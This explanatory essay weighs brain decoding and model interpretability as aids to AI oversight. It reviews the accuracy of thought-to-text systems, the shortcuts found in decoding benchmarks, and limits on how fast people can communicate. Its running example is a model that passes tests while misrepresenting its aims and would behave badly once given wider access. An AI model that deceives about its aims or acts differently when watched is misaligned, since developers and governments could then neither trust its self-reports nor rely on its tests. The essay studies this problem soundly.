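# Mind-reading technology as a means to AI safety: the arguments for and against

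## What it means to read a mind, and what is claimed for it

Mind-reading technology infers what a person thinks, or what an AI model computes, from activity inside the brain or the model rather than from speech, writing or behaviour. For people, sensors record brain signals and programs translate the recordings into words, images or intentions. For AI models, researchers inspect the numbers and working notes that a model produces on its way to an answer. Some researchers and entrepreneurs think this technology could make advanced AI safer, either by letting people work more closely with powerful systems or by making lies harder to hide. Others doubt that it would work well enough to help, or expect it to do more harm than good.

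### Alignment, oversight and superhuman models

Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. Some definitions, such as the one in *Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023*, the record of a meeting on brain technology and AI, require behaviour in line with "human values and intentions". This is a stricter standard, since a developer may intend something that most people would not value.

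Oversight means that people check what an AI system does and correct it when needed. Developers need oversight mainly because they cannot be certain that a system is aligned. They run tests, read samples of the system's work and watch for problems after release.

All this gets harder with a superhuman model, one that outperforms the best people at a particular task. Google's AlphaGo was superhuman at the board game Go once it had beaten the champion Lee Sedol in four games out of five, but it could do nothing else. Superintelligence is a much stronger notion, which Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* describes as self-improving AI that far surpasses the best human minds in virtually every domain. A spectator who cannot follow AlphaGo's moves can still count the score at the end, but much of the work that people want from AI has no score. If a model assesses the safety of another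 model and no engineer can follow the assessment, the engineers need some reason to trust it other than their own judgement of the work.

Suppose the head of an AI laboratory tells a government that her company's new model is safe, and she believes it. Her staff tested the model for months and found nothing alarming, and when they asked about its aims, it described them as harmless. She is wrong, because the model behaves well in tests but will behave badly once it has wider access. Mind reading might help here, but much depends on whose mind people read and what they hope to learn from it.

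### Reading a brain and reading a model

Brain decoding infers what a person perceives, says, intends or thinks from recorded brain activity. The sensors may be surgically implanted inside the skull or placed outside it. A program learns from many recordings paired with known answers, such as the sentence the person was writing at the time, and then estimates the answers for new recordings without observing thoughts directly. Decoding that produces written language is usually called thought-to-text.

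Naomi Bashkansky (2026), in *Why I'm leaving OpenAI to build telepathy*, compares thought-to-text to satellite navigation in a city, where a noisy signal can't fix a position alone but is useful when combined with a map and a route. The language model and the context serve as the map. A decoded sentence therefore comes partly from the brain and partly from the program's predictions of what people tend to say. This hardly matters to someone dictating a note, because she can see and correct a mistake, but it matters more if a third party wants to use the sentence as evidence of what she thinks.

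The AI models behind current chatbots are neural networks. Their counterpart to brain activity is their activations, the numbers that a network computes internally while it processes an input. Interpretability is the study of what these internal computations represent and do. One of its tools is the probe, a small classifier that researchers train to read one property, such as deception, from the activations. Much like a brain decoder, a probe learns from examples with known answers. Activations can be recorded far better than brain activity, so the hard part is working out what they mean. An engineer with full access to a model can copy every activation exactly, run the same input a thousand times, and change a single number to see what follows, which nobody can do with a brain.

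Many models also write a chain of thought, which is reasoning text that comes before the answer. Anyone with access to the text can read it without special tools. Reading it is closer to hearing a person think aloud than to scanning a brain, because the chain of thought is itself an output of the network and may omit or misstate what led to the answer.

Reading a brain is also different from writing to one. A brain-computer interface passes signals between a brain and a computer, in either direction or both. A cochlear implant writes to the brain by feeding sound from a microphone into a deaf person's hearing system. Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, works in both directions, according to F-NEWS's *Musk verspricht Telepathie per Hirnchip*. Its "Telepathy" implant turns intended speech into computer output, while "Blindsight" would supply images to the brains of blind people. Both are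 still experimental, and the American regulator has approved neither.

A device that only reads can speed up a person's instructions to an AI system, but not the system's reply, which she must still see or hear. In *No, We Should Not Develop Telepathy*, Decker raises this point against Conduit, the thought-to-text company that Bashkansky joined. He describes its technology as "read only". Bashkansky forecasts that Conduit will begin work on what she calls "general write" around 2030.

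Writing to a brain is also dangerous. Wait But Why's *Neuralink and the Brain's Magical Future*, a long explanatory essay built around interviews with Musk, warns that a hacker who could put information into a brain might change the victim's vote, or even her identity, without her noticing. An interface that wrote well enough could in principle make the laboratory head believe that her model was safe, and she would then pass every test of her sincerity. The counterpart for models is activation engineering, mentioned in the workshop record, which steers a model by altering its activations.

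### What an honest answer leaves open

Honesty is saying what one believes. The laboratory head is honest, so a perfect lie detector (any test that classifies statements as honest or dishonest) would rightly clear her. But her model is unsafe, and no scan of her brain could have revealed that, because she does not know it. Conversely, a head who privately thinks her model is dangerous but calls it safe is lying, even if the model turns out to be harmless.

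A lie detector for people tests whether a statement matches the speaker's belief, so its result is evidence about the truth only as far as the speaker is in a position to know. If the head of an AI laboratory has read the results of a model's tests and says they showed nothing alarming, her honesty is good evidence about those results. It is much weaker evidence about how the model will behave in circumstances that nobody has tested.

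Sincerity is also separate from good intentions. The head might sincerely call her model safe and be equally sincere in saying that she plans to use it to ruin her competitors. People with good intentions also sometimes lie. Keller's *Don't Build Mindreading* gives the example of Oskar Schindler, who repeatedly deceived the Nazi state and saved more than 1,000 Jewish lives.

Suppose the head also promises to withdraw the model if it misbehaves. Even if she honestly intends to do so today, she may change her mind next year under commercial pressure, or her board may replace her with somebody who promised nothing. A scan on the day of the promise cannot rule out either. Repeated scans might reveal a change of mind after it had happened, which is useful, but they would not make her keep her promise.

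Detecting an intention and judging whether it is good are different tasks, but they are easily confused. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Don't Build Mindreading* proposed that candidates for powerful positions should first pass tests of whether they have good intentions, mean to do what they have said they would do, and hide no ulterior motives. A good enough decoder might find a present plan or a concealed motive, since these are at least the kind of thing a person has in mind. Judging whether an intention is good also requires a standard, which somebody has to supply. Another commenter expected existing institutions to supply it, "with an eye for obedience and loyalty".

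It is also hard to say what counts as a model's belief. One workable definition is that a model is honest when its answer agrees with what its activations represent as correct, though how well the word "belief" fits is disputable. Suppose the model in the example represents its aims as harmful but describes them as harmless. A good probe could then detect the mismatch. But the model's activations may not represent how it will behave once it has wider access. In that case its answer, like the head's, is honest in this limited sense but wrong.

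The two cases are connected because the head relied partly on the model's account of itself. If the model had lied, she would have been sincerely mistaken. Testing the model's honesty might prevent that error, which a test of her own honesty would miss.

### Four claims

Advocates want to read minds for two main purposes, faster collaboration and verified honesty. Each purpose can apply to people or to models, which makes four claims that need different evidence.

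| Whose mind | Faster collaboration | Verified honesty |
|---|---|---|
| A person's | People who pass their thoughts straight to an AI system could direct and correct it quickly enough to keep pace as it becomes superhuman. | Developers and governments could prove to one another that they mean what they say about their models and plans, and so trust each other enough to avoid a reckless race. |
| A model's | People who see a model's internal states could understand its work, and step in, sooner than its written answers allow. | Developers could check whether a model's statements about its actions and aims match its internal states, and so catch a deceptive model before it does harm. |

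Bashkansky argues that reading people's minds would speed up their collaboration with AI. In her imagined working morning in 2027, she glances over plots and paragraphs that an AI agent has produced, and a headband picks up her confusion and annoyance. Conduit's model turns these into written requests and sends them to the agent every ten seconds. Before arguing against the technology, Keller states both claims made for reading people: that it would let them keep pace with superhuman models, and that it would "create trust through verified honesty".

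It is less clear who in this exchange argues that reading a model would make collaboration faster. Bashkansky comes close when she writes that she wants to feel what her coding agent feels, but that would require writing to her brain as well as reading the agent's internal states.

The claims about people also differ in whether the decoder can rely on the person's cooperation. Someone who uses thought-to-text for her work wants it to succeed, but a lie detector has to work on someone who may want it to fail, and it has to find what she would rather hide. Musk told Wait But Why that people's thoughts would not be open to others, because "you would have to will it". If he is right, such an interface could carry messages but could not verify a person's honesty against her wishes.

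One commenter on *Don't Build Mindreading* similarly expected that, by default, a headband would read only words on which a trained user deliberately concentrates. Decker argues instead that a device sensitive enough to act on barely voiced thoughts about a lunch appointment could also act on barely voiced political discontent. Bashkansky's sketch fits Decker's view better, since its user does not spell out her requests even silently. But the sketch describes a hoped-for product, and only experiments can show how much can be read from a real signal.

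Some proposals would instead use brain recordings to teach models what people value. The 2023 workshop listed several, including a decoder that infers a "value space" from a very large collection of brain data, and an interface that turns people's reactions to hypothetical actions into a reward signal, the score that an AI system learns to increase. These proposals are for training a model and would not by themselves help anyone keep pace with it or find out whether it was lying. They may also backfire. A commenter on *Don't Build Mindreading* feared that models trained on human brain activity would learn to manipulate people more effectively, especially if brain states became the target of the reward.

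### How the debate arose

People have claimed to read thoughts by machine for more than a century. In 1908, Frederick Peterson, a professor of psychiatry at Columbia University, announced a thought-reading "psychometer" (Wright, 2026, *This Startup Will Pay You $50 to Let AI Read Your Mind*).

The link with AI safety became prominent in April 2017, when Musk presented Neuralink in an interview with Wait But Why. Toh (2017) reported on the interview on 21 April in *Elon Musk Outlines His Mission to Link Human Brains With Computers*. Musk argued for a merge, the joining of a human mind and an AI system so closely that they act as one agent. Sam Altman, who had founded OpenAI with Musk, also proposed a merge that year in his blog post *The Merge*, where he described electrodes in the brain as only one way to achieve it.

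The discussion then moved to alignment researchers' forums. In 2021 Luke Muehlhauser doubted that brain-computer interfaces would help with alignment. niplav replied in *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*, weighing the arguments on both sides and concluding that nobody had explained in enough detail how such interfaces would lead to safe AI. The subject came up again at a Foresight meeting in Paris in November 2022. In January 2023 sixteen researchers and specialists held the two-hour workshop on neurotechnology and alignment, with a keynote by David Dalrymple.

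The latest round of the debate began when Bashkansky, who according to NDTV Profit had spent 18 months on OpenAI's model safety and alignment team, resigned on 23 July 2026 and started at Conduit the next day. She published her reasons on 4 August and announced the move on X on 5 August. Keller and Decker replied with their essays against the technology. Bashkansky wrote under the LessWrong copy of Keller's essay that she would not comment on its substance for now.

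## What brain decoding can and cannot read today

Both claims made for reading people's minds assume a decoder that can recover what someone is thinking. Today's decoders recover only words that a person hears, types, tries to say or silently recites on request. Their accuracy varies greatly with the sensor, the task and how much of the sentence a language model could have guessed without the brain data.

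### From signal to sentence

A thought-to-text system starts from a recording, a grid of numbers with a row for each sensor and a column for each moment. Jayalath and Parker Jones (2026), in *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text*, used recordings of a volunteer listening mostly to audiobooks. For each word, they took a window covering the three seconds after it began, with 50 readings a second from each of 306 sensors. Each window holds about 46,000 numbers, and the word leaves only a faint trace in them.

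A neural network called an encoder then compresses each window into a vector, a list of about a thousand numbers. Language models already represent words as vectors of this kind, and words with related meanings tend to have similar vectors. During training, the researchers adjust the encoder until the vector for a recording is close to the vector for the word the volunteer was hearing.

To read a new recording, the system compares its vector with those of all the candidate words and turns the similarities into probabilities. A recording might fit "water" best and "nurse" almost as well. Other systems match the signal to units smaller than words. Brain2Qwerty, Meta's decoder for typed sentences, first predicts characters, and some decoders for implants first predict phonemes, the sounds that make up words.

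Finally a language model helps to choose among the possible sentences. Jayalath and Parker Jones score a candidate sentence y, made of the words w₁ to wₙ, as

S(y) = A(w₁) + … + A(wₙ) + λ log p(y)

Here A(w) measures how well the recording at that position fits the word w, p(y) is the probability that the language model gives to the sentence, and λ sets the weight of the language model. When λ is zero, the output depends only on the recording. When λ is very large, the output is the sentence with the highest p(y), whatever the recording. The best λ fell from 1.5 to 0.5 as the researchers supplied more recordings of each word, which makes sense, since a decoder with better evidence from the brain can rely less on the language model.

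Most studies report a word error rate, which is the number of words a decoder gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words in the correct sentence. A character error rate does the same for letters. Two systems with the same rate may still have done very different things. *Brain-to-Language Decoding*, a survey of the field by Yang, Duan and colleagues (2026), explains that a line of decoded text may be a choice from a list of candidates, a word-for-word transcript or a reconstruction of the meaning, and that each needs its own test.

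### What the sensors pick up

People usually speak two or three words a second, and functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) is too slow to separate them. It tracks changes in blood oxygen, which lag behind neural activity by seconds. *Towards decoding individual words from non invasive brain recordings* points out that each image therefore mixes all the words from a window of several seconds.

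Magnetoencephalography (MEG) and electroencephalography (EEG) are fast enough for single words, but both record from outside the skull and blur together activity from different places. Implanted electrodes are precise in time and place. Kunz, Krasa and colleagues (2025), in *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, recorded from grids of 64 electrodes, each 1.5 millimetres long, and summed the activity every 10 or 20 milliseconds. But such grids cover only small patches of the brain, and a surgeon has to implant them.

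| Method | What it measures | Speed | Precision in place | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fMRI | Changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity | Seconds | Millimetres, over the whole brain | Lying in a large scanner |
| MEG | Magnetic fields outside the skull | Milliseconds | Blurred | An expensive and cumbersome machine |
| EEG | Electrical activity at the scalp | Milliseconds | More blurred | A cap or headband |
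| Implanted electrodes | Voltages from nearby neurons | Milliseconds | Very fine, but only around the electrodes | Brain surgery |

Decoding is much more accurate with MEG than with EEG. *Decoding speech from non-invasive brain recordings* (Défossez, Caucheteux and colleagues, 2022) tested whether a system could match three seconds of brain signal to the natural speech a volunteer was hearing. With MEG, the correct segment was among the system's top ten guesses up to 72.5% of the time, out of 1,594 segments. With EEG, the figure was 19.1%, though out of 2,604 segments. *Brain-to-Text Decoding* (2025), the first paper on Brain2Qwerty, allows a fairer comparison because volunteers did the same typing task with each device. The character error rate was 32% with MEG and 67% with EEG.

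This is a problem for anyone who wants to read thoughts with a headband. According to Tom's Hardware's *Basement AI lab captures 10,000 hours of brain scans*, Conduit combines EEG with other sensors, including fNIRS, which tracks blood oxygen by shining light through the scalp and so is slow in some of the same ways as fMRI. Its training headsets weigh four pounds, and it plans lighter ones for use. Conduit would have to get far more out of these signals than Meta got out of EEG. It might, since it has far more recordings, but the best published results without surgery come from MEG machines, which people can't wear in daily life.

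### Heard stories and typed sentences

In *Semantic reconstruction of continuous language from non-invasive brain recordings*, Tang, LeBel and colleagues (2023) tried to recover the meaning of continuous language from fMRI scans. Each volunteer supplied 16 hours of training data. The system then used new scans to steer a language model as it generated text. The researchers tested it on people listening to stories, imagining stories and watching silent films.

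The decoder's word error rates were very high, at 92 to 94%. Matuschak, in a note on the study, calls these rates misleading because the decoder captures the gist of a passage and not its wording. That is a reasonable defence, but a paraphrase has limited uses. It may be enough for a patient who wants a window closed, but it is poor evidence of what somebody said to herself, because it can easily lose a "not" or an "unless".

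Meta's team chose a task with a clearer signal. For the first version of Brain2Qwerty, 35 healthy volunteers memorised short sentences and then typed them without seeing what they typed. *Reading Minds, No Brain Implant Required* reports that the sentences were in Spanish and five to eight words long, and that the MEG recordings covered about 5,100 of them. The system needed the exact time of every keystroke to match the signal to the letters.

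Zhang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Accurate Decoding of Natural Sentences from Non-Invasive Brain Recordings*, removed that requirement in the second version. Nine people spent ten hours each in the MEG machine and typed 22,000 sentences between them. They heard a sentence, paused and typed it, again without seeing the text. *Text Without Typing* describes how the system turns the recording into a sentence:

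1. An encoder converts the brain signal into a string of characters.
2. A second network groups the characters into words, using the spaces in the string, and produces a vector for each word.
3. A small language model, which the researchers adapted to this task, takes the characters and the word vectors and writes a corrected sentence.

Meta's non-invasive brain-to-text system had an average word error rate of 39%, and the best participant's was 22%. The Decoder's *Meta's non-invasive brain-to-text AI is closing the gap with surgical implants* reports that the system reproduced 28% of this participant's sentences perfectly and another 19% with one wrong word. Implants achieve a word error rate below 2% for typing.

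It is hard to tell how much the second version improved on the first. *Text Without Typing* gives a word error rate of 43% for the first version, but The Decoder's account suggests that this figure comes from combining the new encoder with the first version's correction method, a table of likely letter sequences. If so, the original system never achieved 43% on its own, and replacing the table with a language model lowered the error rate by only four percentage points.

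Meta's *From Brain Waves to Words* (2026) makes a more flattering comparison, between the second version's 61% word accuracy and 8% for "other non-invasive methods". The 8% may refer to Tang and colleagues' study, since its word error rate of 92% implies that accuracy. That study tried to recover the gist of stories using a slow scanner, whereas Brain2Qwerty decodes brain activity while people move their fingers. Most of the activity it can measure comes from the motor cortex, which controls those movements. Meta also calls the system "capable of real-time sentence decoding", while The Decoder says it hasn't reached real-time use.

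Brain2Qwerty is therefore closer to a typing device than to a reader of thoughts. Its users had a specific sentence in mind and were making the movements to type it. It could still be very valuable to someone who has lost the ability to speak, provided it also works for people who can only attempt to type. The published tests involved healthy volunteers.

### How much of the text comes from the brain

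One participant in the second Brain2Qwerty study typed "cars are not allowed on this road", and the system produced "had she not fallen down the stairs". The system's language model writes fluent sentences even when the signal is poor, so nobody can tell from the text alone that the output is wrong.

Without a language model, the encoder had a word error rate of 55%, so much of the text must come from the recordings. Adding the language model cut the word error rate to 39% but raised the character error rate from 28% to 31%. The output had more correct words but was further, letter by letter, from what the person had typed.

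Decoders for implants usually rely on language models too. The decoder in *End-to-End Intracortical Speech Decoding from Neural Activity* (Khanday, Gonzalez-Lopez and colleagues, 2026) did not use one, and its character error rate was 23.8% for a participant with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that gradually paralyses the body. The signal from an implant can evidently provide much of the information needed to decode speech.

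A good way to find out what the brain data contributes is to remove it and run everything else unchanged. Jayalath and Parker Jones did this with 100 short sentences that a patient might say to hospital staff. They assembled the sentences from words their volunteer had heard at different times and gave the system five recordings of each word.

| What the system received | Word error rate |
|---|---|
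| Language model alone | 73.8% |
| Brain recordings alone | 74.3% |
| Brain recordings and language model | 36.6% |
| Outputs for real recordings, matched to the wrong words, and language model | 88.3% |
| Artificial noise and language model | 97.1% |

The language model alone, without brain recordings, achieved about a quarter of the reduction in error. Shuffling the brain decoder's outputs, so that each was paired with a different word, produced more errors than using the language model alone, presumably because false evidence pulls the system away from likely sentences. The error fell to 36.6% only with the matching recordings, which is good evidence that the system was reading something specific to each word.

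Other conditions also made the test easier. The vocabulary had 92 words, and the system knew how many words each sentence contained. The researchers' instructions to the language model described the hospital setting, and the error rose to 55.2% when they used a generic instruction instead. With one recording of each word instead of five, the error was 65.6%.

Language models can make decoding look more successful than it is, and so can the way a recording is divided. *Decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings across 723 participants* (2024) introduced an influential method that decodes all the words of a sentence together, using a fixed-length window of the recording that begins at the start of each word. These windows overlap, so a network can infer how far apart two words began from the stretch of signal their windows share. Short gaps suggest short words such as "the",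 so the network can narrow down the words without learning anything about the brain.

Jayalath and Parker Jones tested this by replacing the recordings with an artificial signal unrelated to the speech, while still cutting the windows at the true times. The decoder reached 22.0% accuracy on the 50 most common words, against 22.3% with real recordings. Given only the gaps between words, it reached 22.9%. When they decoded each word separately, so that the decoder could not use the gaps, accuracy fell to 9.5% with real recordings and 5.8% with the artificial signal.

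The first Brain2Qwerty passed a similar test. Its accuracy per character was 34.9% with real recordings and 6.8% with artificial ones, compared with about 3.5% by chance. The second version doesn't use windows aligned to keystrokes, so it can't use this particular shortcut.

These checks are recent, and the field needed them. In *Unlocking Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text*, Jayalath, Landau and Parker Jones wrote that decoders without implants had not yet even beaten chance on standard measures, then presented a result that they said did. An impressive decoded sentence is hard to judge without knowing what the same system would have produced from someone else's brain activity.

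The question is especially important for Conduit because its volunteers chat with a language model while wearing the headset, and a chat is highly predictable. If the model has just asked about someone's favourite holiday, a second model could write a plausible answer without any headset data. A convincing test would give the decoder the whole conversation but replace the headset recordings with ones from another moment, and show that the output got much worse.

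### The price of more data

Conduit says it has collected about 10,000 hours of recordings from thousands of people, in two-hour sessions over six months, and believes this is the largest dataset of its kind. The company wants to decode the content of what a person is about to say or type from recordings of the seconds beforehand. It says its model began to work across different people, booths and equipment at around 4,000 to 5,000 hours of data. Tom's Hardware gives no error rate, mentions no outside test, and says that Conduit planned to describe its decoder in a later release.

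More data does seem to help. Zhang and colleagues found that accuracy improved log-linearly, which means in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of data. If H is the number of hours and S the score,

S(H) = a + b log₁₀ H

and so S(10H) − S(H) = b. Multiplying the data by ten always buys the same gain, b, however much there was to begin with. Going from 10 hours to 100 costs 90 hours, and the next equal gain costs 900.

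If Conduit's decoder also improves by the same amount with each tenfold increase in data, it will need another 90,000 hours to repeat the improvement it got between 1,000 and 10,000 hours. At 10,000 hours every six months, recording that much would take four and a half years, and the next tenfold increase would take 45. Conduit could record faster by opening more booths, and it cut its cost per usable hour by about 40% between May and October, but that saving is small compared with the cost of collecting ten times as much data.

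The rule also can't hold forever. *Text Without Typing* reports that the character error rate of Brain2Qwerty's encoder fell from roughly 50% with 20 hours of data to roughly 25% with 90. If that trend continued, the error would reach zero at about 400 hours, which is implausible for such a noisy signal. The researchers ran out of data before they could find where the curve flattens. A better sensor or method could lower the error for any given amount of data.

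It isn't clear whether hours of data from many people are as useful for decoding as the same number of hours from one person. Conduit's thousands of volunteers can have averaged at most about five hours each. Other projects have recorded individuals for much longer. *Cephalonauts One* (2026) provides 30 hours of fMRI from each of three people listening to French podcasts, and decoding kept improving with more data from the same person. The main volunteer in *LibriBrain100* (2026), a public collection of MEG recordings, listened to about 80 hours of speech.

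Public collections like these let researchers compare decoders on the same recordings, and the group behind *LibriBrain100* runs a competition on it. But they cover only heard speech, recorded in one kind of scanner, so they can't confirm a company's claims about people who are about to speak while wearing its headset. Jayalath, Ballyk and Parker Jones (2026), in *A Common Measure of Communication for Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces*, say that the field has no common measure of progress. They propose measuring how much information a decoder conveys about the words a user may want. By that standard, a decoder may fall short even if it scores perfectly on its own list of 50 words, because the user still can't say most things.

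### Words on the way out and words kept in

Yang and colleagues describe recordings of natural speech in which neurons in the frontal cortex carried information about the structure, sounds and syllables of the next word. This information appeared in successive peaks before the speaker began, so Conduit's aim of reading a sentence a few seconds early is not absurd. Timing alone can't show that the speaker was unaware of what she was about to say, so it isn't enough to call these signals preconscious.

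Inner speech, the voice in which many people talk to themselves, is a different target for decoding because it need not lead to speaking. Kunz and colleagues studied it in four people with severe speech impairments from ALS or a stroke, all with electrodes in the motor cortex. They found that a word produced a similar pattern of brain activity whether a participant tried to say it, imagined saying it, heard it or read it. The patterns for imagined words were mostly weaker versions of those for attempted speech.

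Three of the participants then silently recited sentences shown to them, and a decoder transcribed these in real time. With a vocabulary of 50 words, the word error rates were 14%, 24% and 33%. Two participants also tried a vocabulary of 125,000 words, with error rates from 26% to 54%. Accuracy varies a good deal between people. In an earlier implant study, *Representation of internal speech by single neurons in human supramarginal gyrus*, decoders identified which of eight items a person was saying internally 79% of the time for one participant and 23% for the other, where chance is 12.5%.

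Kunz and colleagues looked for inner speech that they had not asked for, since reciting a sentence on cue differs from thinking privately. Two participants counted coloured shapes on a screen, and the decoder, restricted to number words, produced numbers that tended to rise as the count went on. This is evidence that inner speech can be decoded without an instruction to speak inwardly, although counting is an unusually orderly kind of thought. When the researchers asked people to think about, for example, a favourite film quotation, the decoded sentences were "largely gibberish with occasional plausible phrases". The researchers chose not to publish these sentences because they could not tell whether the phrases matched what anyone had been thinking.

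Bigger datasets will not easily solve this, because there is no ground truth to train on. *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG* (Marquardt, Alchanat and Jain, 2026) argues that nobody can collect recordings of spontaneous inner monologue paired with its true wording. A person asked afterwards may misremember or withhold what she thought, and interrupting her changes the monologue. The paper uses silent reading instead, because the words on the page are known. A decoder trained that way may still fail on thoughts that are not in tidy sentences, or not in words at all.

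Suppose these problems were solved, and a decoder could transcribe the inner speech of the laboratory head who says that her model is safe. If the transcript read "the model is safe", she may believe it, or she may be rehearsing tomorrow's statement or repeating with contempt what her deputy said. Inner speech is evidence about her beliefs, as a diary is, but it doesn't settle what she believes. Beliefs also persist while people are thinking about something else, so a transcript of her inner speech can omit what she believes about her model.

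Intentions raise a similar difficulty. Kunz and colleagues found a "motor-intent" dimension that separates trying to say a word from merely imagining it. But an intention about the next second has little in common with an intention to withdraw a dangerous model next year. None of these studies tried to detect lies, which needs separate experiments.

### What a decoder needs from the person

Most decoders still need recordings from the person they are meant to read. In Kunz and colleagues' study, each participant contributed up to an hour of inner speech, on top of earlier recordings of attempted speech. Training on other people's data also helps. *Text Without Typing* reports that, for the median participant, Brain2Qwerty's word error rate was 66.5% when it was trained on that person alone and 47.8% when it was trained on all nine participants, but each of the nine had still spent ten hours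 being recorded. Conduit claims that its model works across people. If that holds up, it would matter more for privacy than how many hours of data Conduit has, because a decoder that needs no training on a particular person needs less of her consent.

Even after a decoder has been trained, the person can change the brain signals it reads. Kunz and colleagues asked a participant to memorise sequences of arrows, sometimes by repeating the directions to herself and sometimes by picturing them. She remembered every sequence either way, but the signal in her speech area was stronger when she used words. Someone who doesn't want their thoughts decoded could therefore try to think in pictures. They could also silently recite a nursery rhyme, which takes no training.

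However, staying silent does not guarantee privacy. A decoder trained only on attempted speech also picked up cued inner speech at better than chance, so a device built for deliberate communication can reveal words the user did not mean to share. Kunz and colleagues tested two remedies. In offline tests, a decoder trained to treat inner speech as silence mostly ignored it and still read attempted speech well. For devices that run on inner speech, they added a lock that opens when the user silently says a keyword. In real-time tests with one participant, the system correctly detected whether she had said the keyword 98.75% of the time.

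Both remedies suit a device designed to serve its user. Musk has said that people would have to choose to transmit their thoughts. This evidence suggests that engineers can largely build that requirement into an implant, but engineers with other instructions could leave it out.

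## Would faster communication let people keep pace?

Suppose a headband could accurately transcribe the thoughts of a willing user. She might still fall behind a superhuman model, since telling a machine what to do is only part of working with it. The argument that faster communication would let people keep pace has four premises:

1. As AI systems improve, people become the slowest part of the work they share with them.
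2. The delay lies in expressing what they want, by typing or speaking.
3. A decoder that reads their thoughts would remove this delay.
4. People who can express themselves faster can oversee AI systems better.

Musk has long made the case for the first two. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, quote him on the need for a direct link to the brain: "You just can't communicate through your fingers. It's just too slow." Alexander Embiricos, who leads product development for OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has said something similar. (An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps by itself.) TechBriefly's *OpenAI Codex head says human typing speed is a bottleneck for AGI* (2025) reports that he called the speed at which people type, or juggle tasks while writing prompts, the "current underappreciated limiting factor" on AI that reasons as well as people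 do.

Bashkansky gives the fullest recent statement of the argument in her essay, through three imagined scenes that she considers optimistic but highly plausible. In the 2027 scene, Codex assigns each of her decoded requests to a subagent, a helper that works on one task. When she wonders whether a piece of mathematics might be useful, a subagent starts looking into it. While making coffee, she briefly thinks about what to tell a job candidate at lunch the next day, and Codex decides to update a chart she might want to show.

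By 2030, AI companies have trained their models to accept the decoder's internal vectors without translating them into text, so she can send mental images as well as words. Working without the headband now feels to her like talking to a powerful alien that wants to help but isn't sure what she wants. By 2035, the technology also writes to her brain. She wonders about a problem, glimpses websites, gets flashes of intuition and arrives at an answer. She calls this a future with a human in the loop, meaning a person still takes part in what the system does.

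### How fast people can say what they want

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. An English letter carries much less information than the number of keys on a keyboard suggests, because readers can usually guess what comes next. The usual estimate is about one bit per character. If a word and the space after it take six characters,

bits per second = words per minute × 6 ÷ 60

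Someone typing 40 words a minute therefore produces about 4 bits a second, and someone speaking 150 words a minute produces about 15.

Zheng and Meister collected measurements of this kind from nearly a century of research and concluded that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits a second. For each activity they asked how many different actions a person could have chosen in the time available, counting only differences that mattered to the task. In typing, for example, hitting a key harder does not count because it does not change the text.

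| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 5 |
| Typing English at 120 words a minute | 10 |
| Playing the video game StarCraft professionally | 10 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | 12 |
| Listening to English | 13 |
| Memorising a shuffled pack of cards | 18 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Recognising objects | 30–50 |
| Speaking, across 17 languages | 39 |

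"About 10" is evidently a loose description. The estimate of 39 bits a second for speech is three times the one for listening to English, presumably because the two rest on different assumptions about how much a listener can predict from context. But even 50 bits a second is far less than the roughly one billion that Zheng and Meister estimate the senses take in.

The Rubik's cube is the most useful case because it separates taking in information from acting on it. A record-holder looked at the cube for about 5.5 seconds, put on a blindfold and solved it from memory. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so he took in 65 bits at roughly 12 bits a second, with little need for his fingers. If fingers limited people's speed, he should have taken in the cube much faster than he solved it, but the two phases took similar amounts of time. In The Transmitter's *Explaining 'the largest unexplained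 number in brain science'*, Meister says that neither the fingers nor the larynx is "a tight bottleneck".

Zheng and Meister call the contrary belief "the Musk illusion". People could think any one of about a thousand things in the next second, so they feel as if they could think them all at once, but they think them one at a time. Zheng and Meister predict that an implant would let Musk communicate at about 10 bits a second, and suggest that he use a telephone instead of an implant.

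The published replies mostly accept the figure but dispute its implications. According to Xie and Alanwar's *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), the neuroscientists Sauerbrei and Pruszynski object that the limit applies to deliberate thought but not to the unconscious control of movement. Walking, for example, may involve far more information than anyone consciously handles. But Sauerbrei called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight", according to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025). Instructing an AI system is a conscious task, so the objection does little to help the argument for decoding.

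Matt Angle works for Paradromics, which makes brain implants and so has a commercial interest in the question. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, he argues that detailed recordings can be useful even if thinking is slow, just as a speed camera needs a sharp picture to read a number plate of only a few characters. He also points out that a paralysed person may want to move her own arm again, not just tell a robot what to fetch. Both are good reasons to build better implants, but neither implies that a healthy supervisor would have more to say per second. Angle also suggests that, on these figures, the mind limits how fast the body can act.

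A more important gap in the evidence, according to Jiang (2026) in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, is that all the measurements come from people using their bodies to perform tasks, so they could miss any faster stream of plans or meanings inside the brain. Jiang doubts that such a stream could be orders of magnitude faster, because the brain evolved to control a body that moves at a certain pace. The main brain rhythms have similar frequencies in mammals with very different brain sizes, which fits this view but doesn't prove it. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist whom Scientific American interviewed about the estimate, thinks that "no amount of neural engineering" may get around the limit.

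A typist producing 4 bits a second is well below Zheng and Meister's figure, so there is some room for improvement, but ordinary speech already closes most of that gap.

### Dictation as the rival

Decker makes the same point. Lots of people type fast, he writes, and anyone who can't can dictate, because transcription software already works well. We should therefore compare a thought decoder with a microphone, which is cheap and needs no training on the user's brain. Even implants are still slower than dictation. The speech implant that Zheng and Meister cite reached 62 words a minute, less than half the speed of ordinary speech.

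Bashkansky's 2027 scene does not require an especially fast decoder either. She looks at a plot, a paragraph and some equations for ten seconds each, and the decoder produces three requests totalling 48 words. That is 96 words a minute, slower than she could speak. She benefits because she can give instructions while she reads, without stopping to put them into words.

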